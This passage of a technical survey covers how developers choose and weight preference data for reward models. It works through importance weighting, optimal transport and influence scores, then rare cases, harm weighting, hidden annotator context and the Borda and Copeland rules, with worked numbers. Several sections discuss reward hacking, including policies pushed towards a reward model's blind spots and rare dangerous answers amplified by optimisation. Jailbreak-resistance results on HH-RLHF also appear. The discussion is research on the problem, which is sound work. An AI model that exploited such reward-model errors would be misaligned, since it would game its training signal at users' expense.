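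A developer also has only a sample of the target. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that adds up the distance from the selected data to the target sample, the distance from that sample to the test data, the training error, a term for limited sample sizes, and the error of the best model that the pool could produce. Choosing data to match the sample reduces only the first of these directly. If the sample misrepresents actual use, or the pool lacks a necessary skill, better matching will not help. The proof assumes an error measure suited to predicting numbers, so it applies to the Bradley-Terry loss only by analogy.

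Nayak and colleagues also bound how much the best-matched subset can gain over a random one. The part of the bound that depends on B, the number of selected examples, is proportional to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 8,192 features, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this part by only 0.04%. They point out that real data may vary in far fewer dimensions, in which case the advantage would fade faster. In their experiments the advantage often did fade faster, and random subsets frequently matched or beat targeted ones at larger sizes.

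### From a distance to a score for each example

Just and colleagues turn the distance into a score for each training example. The mathematics of optimal transport gives every example a price: the rate at which the distance rises as mass is added there. In the example pool the prices are 0 for coding, 1 for chat and 2 for crisis, which are the costs of moving each category's surplus to coding. Extra mass for one example has to come from the others, so the score is the example's price minus the average price of the rest. The average over the 10,000 pairs is 0.8, so the scores are:

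- coding: 0 − 0.8 = −0.8
- chat: 1 − 0.8 = +0.2
- crisis: 2 − 0.8 = +1.2

A negative score means that adding more pairs of that kind would bring the training set closer to the target. Crisis pairs score worst because the pool has too many of them and moving them adds a lot to the transport distance. The scores remain valid for changes to the mix within a certain range. If the developer kept deleting crisis pairs, they would no longer score worst once they fell below 0.05% of the training set.

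Kang and colleagues use these scores to choose data for a model that has already had some training. They argue that after brief fine-tuning on a small dataset, the model's effective training data is a mix of old and new, so the new data should correct the imbalance in the old data instead of matching the target. In their example, a model trained on 99% cats and 1% dogs must handle equal numbers of both. Their method selects only dogs, whereas matching the target would make half the selection cats, which the model already handles well.

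The same reasoning applies to a reward model trained on the example pool. If the developer adds 500 pairs in the same proportions as actual use, the distance to deployment falls from 0.499 to 0.475. If all 500 are coding pairs, it falls to 0.461. The method assumes that the candidates resemble the data the model was trained on, and that the target is not too far from those data. It therefore suits a small update to an existing reward model better than training on preference pairs for the first time.

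Kang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, using 2,500 non-toxic texts as the target. The model wrote 25 continuations of each toxic prompt, and before fine-tuning there was a 67% chance that at least one was toxic. Fine-tuning on 20,000 texts chosen by transport reduced this to 28%, compared with 58% for 20,000 random texts and 63% for texts chosen by DSIR, a method that resamples texts by importance weight. DSIR uses cruder features, comparing only the frequencies of words and word pairs, which may partly explain the gap.

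### Adding diversity

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, choose data for a specific task by solving a transport problem in which each of the M target examples sends out mass 1/M. The candidates have no fixed amount to receive, so without a further rule each target example would send everything to its nearest candidate. The method, also called TSDS, therefore minimises a combination of two terms:

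α × (transport cost / scale) + (1 − α) × unevenness

The unevenness term is M times the largest gap between the plan and one that spreads mass equally over all candidates. The best plan then divides each target example's mass equally among its K nearest candidates, and α determines K. For a single target example, the k-th nearest candidate is included if:

α × (sum of how much farther it is than each nearer candidate) / scale < 1 − α

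Suppose the scale is 1, the four nearest candidates are at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and many others are farther away. With α = 0.5, the third candidate qualifies because 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3 is below 0.5, but the fourth does not because 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 1.05 is above it. Each of the three nearest candidates therefore gets a third of the mass. With α = 0.9, the nearest candidate gets all the mass.

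Near-duplicates would distort this division, because 100 copies of one pair would get 100 times the mass of a single pair. TSDS corrects for this by estimating how crowded the area around each candidate is and giving candidates in crowded areas a smaller share. In the paper's example, five candidates surround one target example, and three of them form a cluster. An equal division would give each candidate 1/5, but TSDS gives 1/6 to each clustered candidate and 1/4 to each of the other two. This correction is relevant to datasets with many overlapping pairs, such as UltraFeedback.

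The researchers compared TSDS with a ranking by gradient similarity on three instruction-tuning tasks. They selected 1% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of two language models. TSDS did better on the multilingual and reasoning tasks and slightly worse on the multiple-choice one. Each example had one response and no preference label.

### Partial transport

Ordinary transport must match all the mass in both datasets, including extreme outliers. Partial transport matches only a set quota, below 100%, and leaves out the mass with the highest transport cost. With a quota of 90% in the example, 60.05% of the mass stays in its category and 29.95% moves from chat to coding, for a total transport cost of 0.2995. Nearly all of the unmatched 10% is the pool's surplus of crisis pairs.

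*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses partial transport to leave out labels that look wrong, but it matches the data to the reward model's own predictions, not to deployment. Unbalanced transport, which Nayak and colleagues propose for selection, penalizes unmatched mass instead of setting a fixed quota.

Mass can be hard to match because it is an error or because it is rare. If crisis conversations made up 0.05% of use and the pool had no crisis pairs, that share would have to be matched to chat pairs, over the largest distance of any match. A quota of 99.95% would remove exactly that 0.05%, and the remaining distance would not reflect the gap in the pool.

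### What the features capture

Every distance depends on the features that describe the examples. Most methods use text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. These capture topic and style. If the embedding covers a prompt and its two responses but not the label, reversing the annotator's choice doesn't change it, even though the reward model would learn the opposite preference.

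Loss gradients avoid this problem. A gradient lists how the loss on an example would change if each model parameter increased slightly, so it describes what training on the example would do. Two pairs have similar gradients if training on them would change the reward model's parameters in similar directions. Reversing the label of a pair reverses the direction of its gradient.

Nayak and colleagues compared one kind of gradient feature with two kinds of text embedding. For each of five tasks, they sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by distance from the target sample and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. Only the gradient distances reliably predicted the loss on the target sample. However, the nearest band by one of the text embeddings gave better test scores than the nearest gradient band on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. A low target loss therefore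 does not necessarily mean good performance, at least for instruction data. Gradients also take more compute, although the researchers found that they could use a model with 135 million parameters to select data for much larger ones.

Using a transport distance adds little if a method compares examples one at a time, because there is only one possible transport plan between two single points, and the transport distance equals the ordinary distance. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) selects text preferences for training an image reward model by computing a transport distance between each candidate's gradient and each target gradient, then averaging the results. If each gradient counts as one point, this is the same as averaging ordinary distances.

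In the example, the average distance to actual use is 0.30 for a coding pair, 0.70 for a chat pair and 1.85 for a crisis pair. A developer who selected the 3,000 pairs with the lowest average distance would get only coding pairs. Selecting 3,000 pairs that together match actual use as closely as possible would give about 900 chat pairs and 2,100 coding pairs. Kang and colleagues' scores also favour coding here, but only because the pool has too few coding pairs. If the pool were 90% coding, their scores would favour chat, but the average distances would not change.

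A related weakness of ranking by gradient similarity is that the top candidates can be nearly identical. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026) addresses this by applying transport to all the candidates' gradients together and choosing the candidates that carry the most mass.

### Deriving the influence score

An influence score is more direct than a distance because it estimates how the loss on the target sample would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this technique from statistics into modern machine learning.

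Let L be the average training loss and θ the model's parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of L is zero. Give pair z an extra weight ε, and the new minimum satisfies:

∇L(θ) + ε × ∇loss_z(θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇loss_z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss_z

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the existing data resist a change in each direction. To get the effect on the target loss, multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of that loss:

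influence score = −∇loss_target · H⁻¹ ∇loss_z

A negative score means that more weight on the pair would lower the target loss. Removing a pair from a set of n is the same as setting ε = −1/n, so it should change the target loss by about −1/n times the score.

The Hessian is extremely large for a language model, so many methods replace it with the identity matrix. The score then becomes −∇loss_target · ∇loss_z, which is negative if the pair and the target sample would push the parameters in broadly the same direction. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut but omits the minus sign, so a high score there means a helpful pair.

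### A preference pair with two features

For a Bradley-Terry pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. The gradient is:

∇loss = −(1 − p) × (∇r_preferred − ∇r_rejected)

The factor 1 − p is the force described earlier, and the difference in brackets is its direction. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) applies the influence formula to reward models trained with this loss.

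Suppose a reward model has two parameters, one for accuracy and one for length. Every training pair has an accurate answer and an inaccurate one. The accurate answer is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in 20%, and annotators choose it 75% of the time in both cases. The best fit sets the accuracy parameter to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the length parameter to zero. The Hessian's diagonal entries are then 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its off-diagonal entries are 0.1875 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1125.

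In the target sample, the two answers are equally long and expert annotators always choose the accurate one. The differences in accuracy and length are (1, 0), and p is 0.75, so the target gradient is −0.25 × (1, 0) = (−0.25, 0).

In one candidate pair, the annotator chose an accurate answer that is two units longer than the rejected one. The pair's gradient is −0.25 × (1, 2) = (−0.25, −0.5). Its dot-product score is −(0.25 × 0.25) = −0.0625, so the pair looks helpful, but its full influence score is +0.104, which means the pair is harmful.

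The scores differ because accuracy and length usually go together in the training set. The existing pairs fix the sum of the two parameters fairly firmly but constrain their difference much less. A single training step on the new pair would raise both parameters and lower the target loss. At the new minimum, however, the length parameter is higher and the accuracy parameter is lower, because length now explains some of the preferences that accuracy explained before. The dot product describes the first step, while the full score describes the new minimum. A reward model trained for only a few passes may finish somewhere in between.

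Koh and Liang found a similar problem when they trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7 when they left out the Hessian, but many turned out to be harmful once they included it.

### Approximations for large models

The reward models that Min and colleagues studied used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but they still had 42 million trainable parameters. A full Hessian would have almost two quadrillion entries, so researchers use several techniques to avoid computing it.

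Conjugate gradient finds x = H⁻¹∇loss_target without inverting H, by searching for the x that minimises ½ xᵀHx − xᵀ∇loss_target. Each step needs only the product of H and a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Once x is known, scoring each training pair takes only one dot product with its gradient. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) applied this method to a reward model based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper considered only the LoRA weights, about 0.12% of the total, and estimated each Hessian product from 20 training pairs.

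They also added 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian, an adjustment called damping. This ensures the equations have a solution but can change the answer. In the two-feature example, damping of 0.01 reduces the candidate's score from +0.104 to +0.065, and damping of 0.1 reduces it to −0.056, which makes the harmful pair appear helpful. Very strong damping makes H close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the ranking approaches that of the dot product.

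DataInf replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. If v is the gradient of one training pair and λ is the damping, the approximation that Min and colleagues use is:

H⁻¹ ≈ average over pairs of (1/λ) × [I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)]

Here I is the identity matrix. Because each pair's term has a simple inverse, the calculation reduces to dot products between gradients. In the two-feature example, DataInf classifies the candidate pair as harmful with λ = 0.01 and helpful with λ = 0.1, as does the exact damped calculation.

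Random projection compresses the gradients while approximately preserving their dot products. Min and colleagues shuffled the entries of each gradient, applied a random projection and summed the results in equal-sized bins. This reduced each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 15,000 preference pairs, the total falls from 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes.

### Doubts about influence in deep networks

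The derivation of influence scores assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it, but neural networks typically satisfy neither condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the Hessian may then have no inverse, and that earlier researchers had found influence estimates inaccurate for modern networks.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng et al., 2022) compared influence estimates with the effect of removing an example and retraining from scratch. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Most of the difference had three causes. A network retrained from random parameters can end up at a different solution, damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters, and retraining a network that had not finished learning also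 includes the effect of extra training. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations imprecisely were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence scores accurately estimate what would happen if the model adjusted to the removal of an example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. These estimates are useful for finding mislabelled pairs, but they are weaker evidence about what a new reward model would learn from a dataset filtered by influence.

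Retraining is an unreliable standard because its results depend on the random starting point and the order of the data. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. Scores for single examples can also miss the combined effect of a group. If 20 pairs in a dataset teach the same thing, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all 20 changes a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own influence scores, and adds that the scores need not predict the size of retraining's effect.

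In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained small language models on data with and without sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern. They then scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version, a contrast much like that between a preferred and a rejected response.

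When the pattern was a phrase such as "there are few", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for the largest model contained it. For reflexive pronouns, such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple keyword search found them every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in more detail, was the most consistent. The experiments used small models and no preference data, but the results suggest that the choice of approximation matters.

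### Three verdicts on one pair

The candidate pair from the two-feature example shows how the three methods can disagree. Suppose it is a coding pair, and that pairs with such a long preferred answer make up 0.02% of the pool and 0.01% of use, so they are too rare to noticeably affect the earlier calculations. The transport score in the table uses the earlier cost matrix, which compares only topics.

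| | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this kind of pair common in the target, compared with the pool? | Is it near the part of the target that the training set lacks? | Would training on it lower the target loss? |
| Target sample needs preference labels | No | Only if the features or costs use them | Yes |
| Needs a trained model of the same kind | No | Only for gradient features | Yes |
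| Result for the pair | Weight of 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.104 |
| What the developer would do | Halve its weight | Add more like it | Leave it out |

Importance weighting uses the fact that very long answers are half as common in deployment as in the pool. Transport treats the pair like any other coding pair, which the pool has too few of. The influence score reflects how training on the pair would change the reward model's treatment of length. Gradient features would bring transport closer to the influence score's result, because the pair's gradient is a distance of 0.5 from the target gradient, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary training pair in which the annotator chose the accurate answer.

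In the example, the influence score is the right criterion for lowering the loss on this target sample, because the model is simple enough to meet the assumptions of the derivation. In a large network, estimation errors could easily change the sign of a score this close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also warn that selecting the pairs with the best scores can overfit a small target sample.

An influence score also depends on who labelled the target sample. Min and colleagues recommend designing the sample for its purpose. For example, a sample in which the preferred answers are concise can reveal training pairs that reward length for its own sake. But if the target sample had equally accurate answers and its annotators always chose the one that was a unit longer, the candidate's score would change from +0.104 to −1.46, and the developer would add more pairs like it.

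## Theory of rare cases and learned values

Importance weighting, optimal transport and influence scores usually rely on a target sample to represent deployment. If that sample contains no examples of a rare kind of request, nothing in the calculation favours the pairs that would teach a reward model to handle it.

### The chance of missing a rare case

Suppose that conversations with people in crisis make up 0.05% of use, as in the example pool. The probability that a randomly drawn conversation is not one of these is 0.9995, so the probability that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is 0.9995^n.

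| Conversations in the sample | Chance of no crisis | Expected number of crises |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 5 |

A developer needs about 6,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one crisis. A sample of 10,000 almost always includes some, but too few for a precise estimate. About one in four such samples has two or fewer crises, or eight or more, which makes the estimated share at least 60% too low or too high.

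The problem grows with the number of kinds of rare case. If there are 200 kinds, each with 0.05% of use, together they make up 10% of use. A sample of 1,000 conversations will miss about 121 of the 200 kinds, and even a sample of 10,000 has a 74% chance of missing at least one.

The three methods go wrong in different ways when the target sample contains no crises. Importance weighting gives crisis pairs an estimated weight near zero. The transport calculation treats every crisis pair as surplus mass. Influence scores measure only how training on crisis pairs affects the reward model's performance on ordinary requests. For example, users in the target sample may prefer the fuller answer, while annotators of crisis pairs prefer the answer that leaves out dangerous details. If the reward model does not distinguish crises from ordinary requests well, training on the crisis pairs raises the loss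 on the target sample, so the influence scores mark those pairs as harmful.

Developers can search usage logs for crises instead of sampling at random, but they can only search for cases that they have thought of.

### Weighting by harm

Supporters of matching have a good reply, which is that the developer has chosen the wrong target. What matters is expected harm, so each case should count in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the cost of an error. If an error in a crisis costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the crisis share of the total weight is:

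(0.0005 × 1,000) / (0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.9995 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.4995 = 33%

The methods need no changes. In the example pool, the importance weights become 0.33 for chat, 1.56 for coding and 3.33 for crisis, and the effective sample size is about 5,250, only slightly less than the 5,615 for typical use. This works because the pool has 1,000 crisis pairs. If the developer had first cut the data to match typical use, 10,000 pairs would include only five crisis pairs, each would need a weight of 667, and the effective sample size would be about 45. The developer therefore has to apply harm weights before selecting any data by frequency.

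The reply also depends on someone naming the cases and deciding how severe errors in them are. The weights are very sensitive to both severity and frequency. At a severity of 100, crises get 4.8% of the weight, and at 10,000 they get 83%. If the severity is 1,000 but crises turn out to be twice as common, they get 50%. Preference pairs contain no information about severity. People at risk in a crisis would probably set it higher than people who mainly want better code.

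Rare cases that nobody has named keep a cost of 1, and they lose weight when a named case gains weight. In the example, every other request counts for a third less, including any unnamed danger that is as rare and harmful as the named one.

How much harm an error does also depends more on the particular error than on the topic. In a crisis conversation, a reward model might score a slightly clumsy sentence too highly, or an answer that includes a lethal dose. A topic weight of 1,000 multiplies the penalty for both errors equally. Group-robust training, which concentrates on whichever group of examples has the highest loss, doesn't require developers to set such weights, but they still have to define the groups.

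### Why average accuracy can mislead

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Suppose 0.05% of the starting model's responses are dangerous, and the reward model wrongly scores them 5 points above all the others. It ranks the other responses correctly and gives them nearly equal scores. Only about 0.1% of random pairs contain a dangerous response, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.9%.

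Training the policy changes how common that answer is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the best policy when developers penalise movement away from the starting model:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(s × score)

Here s is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. At s = 1, the dangerous answer's share of responses rises from 0.05% to 6.9%. At s = 2, it rises to 92%, although the reward model is still 99.9% accurate on the starting model's responses.

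The same thing happens when a system generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score. It picks a dangerous answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens 5% of the time for n = 100 and 39% of the time for n = 1,000. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts two results about this method. By the reward model's own scores, the chosen answer beats a random one with probability n/(n + 1), which rises from 80% at n = 4 to 99% at n = 100. However, the regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable, can grow roughly in proportion to √n for a given typical error in the reward model. It could therefore be five times as large at n = 100 as at n = 4.

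Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small error in training can still lead to a policy with high regret. How small the error must be to be reassuring depends on the rarest response that matters. If the average error is E, the error on a response with probability p can be as large as E/p. To guarantee an error below 1 point on the dangerous answer, the average error would have to be below 0.0005 points.

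Better data cannot remove this risk entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, any two reward functions that rank policies in the set differently are "hackable", provided that neither gives every policy the same value. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. The theorem does not establish how large the loss would be or whether training would find such a change.

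The errors may be worst in rare cases. In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) hypothesises that reward models develop blind spots in these cases and that training then pushes policies towards those blind spots. Liu proposes a bound in which one part of the extra error on rare inputs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare training examples. Going from five crisis pairs to 1,000 would make that part about 14 times smaller. The hypothesis is plausible but untested, as this is a position paper without experiments.

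Some reward model errors matter much more than others. If the model scored the dangerous answer 5 points too low, training would make that answer even rarer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies two harmful kinds of error. In the first, a bad answer scores higher than the best answer. In the second, a bad answer gets a middling score and is initially more common than the best answer. In the second case, if the policy's average score is 0.2, the bad answer's is 0.5 and the best answer's is 1.0, training can move the policy towards the bad answer and stall there for a while.

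Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores a bad, a mediocre and a good answer at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them correctly but gives the policy very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the starting policy's responses all get similar scores, so a more accurate reward model is not necessarily better for training.

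Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different percentages of the labels flipped at random. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, with the other nine as imperfect copies. The researchers then optimised Llama 3 8B against each copy. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.75 for picking the best of n answers and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Copies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

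Testing on better-matched responses did not reliably help. When the test responses came from the same Llama model that the researchers were optimising, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the test responses mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared high-ranked responses with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-ranked responses. This suggests that pairs should represent the responses the policy is moving towards as well as those it typically writes now. However, the copies differed only in random label noise, so the experiment did not test errors concentrated in a rare case, about which accuracy would probably predict even less.

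### How the mix sets the value of length

As the earlier example of a length bonus showed, the mix of pairs also affects what a reward model learns about ordinary requests. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 70% of coding pairs and 40% of chat pairs, and that length is the reward model's only input. With 20% coding pairs and 80% chat pairs, the longer answer wins 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46% of the time, and the best-fitting length coefficient is:

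log(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16

When 70% of the pairs are coding pairs, the longer answer wins 61% of the time, so the length coefficient is log(0.61/0.39) = +0.45. The coefficient becomes negative when coding pairs make up less than a third of the data.

Optimisation can greatly amplify this modest difference. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are long and half are short, and s is 10. The formula above gives 17% long answers with the first coefficient and 99% with the second. In the second case, the policy writes long answers to nearly every chat prompt, although people prefer short answers to chat prompts 60% of the time.

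As before, a reward model that can distinguish the two subjects avoids the flip if it has enough pairs, because it learns +0.85 for coding and −0.41 for chat. Large language models can tell code from conversation, so this particular mistake is unlikely in practice. The argument still applies when the relevant difference is too subtle for the reward model to detect, when one side of the difference has too few pairs, or when the inputs do not contain it.

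Halpern and colleagues report that when developers train only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, the best-fitting reward model can rank two responses the wrong way round even if every annotator prefers the same one. All the comparisons share the same parameters, and those that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on the fit. The parameters that best fit these comparisons can reverse a unanimous ranking of two responses whose features differ only slightly. Other researchers have extended the result to more flexible models, though Halpern and colleagues treat fixed features as a convenient special case.

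### One score for each response

Even a reward model of unlimited size gives each response a single score, so its scores depend on the mix of responses in the data. Suppose a user asks which side is right in a political dispute, and the candidate answers are a frank opinion, a balanced overview and a refusal. Half of the annotators prefer them in that order. 40% prefer the overview, then the refusal, then the opinion, and 10% prefer the refusal, then the opinion, then the overview.

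The opinion therefore beats the overview 60% of the time, the overview beats the refusal 90% of the time, and the opinion and the refusal tie. No set of scores can reproduce these figures, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the first two imply that the opinion beats the refusal 93% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a version for any mix of responses, in which the average is over whatever responses the developer sampled for comparison.

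The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. This happens exactly when the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates have the same order.

The table shows the average win rates in the political example for three datasets. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, and the opinion and the overview are always equally common.

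| Dataset | Opinion | Overview | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals are 10% of responses | 54.5% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals are 40% of responses | 53.0% | 63.0% | 38.0% |
| As above, but the group that likes the overview best is 20% of annotators | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.0% |

With the same annotators, the opinion gets the highest score when the data contains few refusals, but the overview does when there are many, because it beats refusals so easily. A developer who matched the responses to a policy's would therefore reward overviews if the policy often refused and opinions if it rarely did.

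Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gets the probability wrong for some pair of responses, another mix of the same responses produces different scores. They find this mix by making one response in the pair more common. This gives the error on that pair more weight, so the average predicted and actual probabilities no longer match and the scores have to change.

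They propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose. In the example, it would learn the 60%, 90% and 50% directly, regardless of how common each response was. They then train a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game between policies.

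An ideal preference model, trained on unlimited pairs that cover all the relevant responses, does not depend on the mix of data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a real one may, because it will be less accurate where there are fewer pairs. A preference model therefore needs examples of rare cases just as much as a reward model does.

The mix of responses can also change by accident, when a language model writes many versions of one answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score. When they added near-duplicates of some descriptions, art scored highest.

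Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have alone. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same with and without the duplicates. The researchers built the case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often duplicates distort real datasets.

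This weighting spreads weight evenly across possible responses, whereas matching deployment spreads it in proportion to use. If the policy refuses 40% of the time, matching keeps all those refusals at full weight, while uniqueness weighting reduces their weight if they are nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues also point out that the weights depend on how the developer measures distance between responses. If the embedding places a refusal that mentions a helpline very close to one that does not, the two will share their weight and get nearly the same score.

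### Hidden context and the choice of annotators

The last row of the political table changes the annotators instead of the responses. When the group that likes the overview best falls from 40% of annotators to 20%, the opinion ranks first again. With this mix of responses, the ranking switches when that group makes up 30% of annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of information hidden context. It is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in. A larger network does not help, because the information is missing from its input. If a prompt reveals the relevant fact about the user, the context is no longer hidden, and the reward model can learn to score answers differently for different people.

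The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some answers include information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. About 80% of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to a high-income student. Including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but the reward model learns a score difference of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so it scores answers with the information lower.

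Reweighting the annotators to match the users can still produce a reward model that makes users worse off on average. If 40% of users have low incomes, the difference becomes log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which still discourages giving the information. The difference becomes positive only above 50%, but giving the information benefits users on average once low-income students exceed 9% of users.

Weighting people by how much is at stake for them would fix this example. If each low-income annotator counts ten times as much, the group has 71% of the weight and the difference becomes +0.92. This is harm weighting applied to people, and someone again has to choose the weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda count.

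Comparisons alone do not show how strongly annotators prefer a response on average. Suppose a response wins 60% of the time with two equally common types of annotator who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both types may choose it 60% of the time, which gives an average score advantage of 0.41. Alternatively, one type may choose it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, which gives an average of 2.76. The combined data look identical in both cases. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, no method can always recover the average, even with unlimited comparisons.

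Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned order matches the order of average benefit if the hidden variation has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. Ordinary inconsistency in people's judgements might roughly meet this requirement. The Pell Grant example violates it because the information matters far more to one group than to the other.

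Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that training then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Reweighting annotators changes a majority label only if it changes which side has the majority. In the Pell Grant example, raising low-income students from 20% to 40% of the weight would not change the label, because they would still be in the minority.

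A preference model also depends on its annotators, since it predicts the choice of an average annotator. However, the policy trained on it can change more gradually as the mix of annotators changes. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups and three responses. When the groups are 32%, 34% and 34% of annotators, maximising the learned reward always produces the first response. At 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, it always produces the second. The Nash policy mixes all three responses, and each one's probability changes by at most three percentage points between the two cases. Munos and colleagues think this better reflects a divided population, although some developers might prefer one consistent answer.

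Collecting more comparisons from each annotator can also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers could then choose openly how to balance the groups. However, the public datasets often don't show which choices came from the same person.

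Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in about half of its pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model does not receive the criterion as an input. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

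| Training pairs | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness resisted jailbreaks well but judged helpfulness no better than chance. Combining the data gave a compromise that depended on how many pairs of each kind the dataset happened to contain. Matching the pairs to typical use, where harmful requests are rare, would shift the mix towards helpfulness and probably make the reward model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

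Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide where the training pairs conflict, for example on answers that are helpful but harmful. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of the range instead of the average lowered one version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left its accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. The method detects disagreement in the data, not a lack of data, so it may not give a wide range to a rare case that the pairs do not cover.

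## Experiments that weight or match the training data

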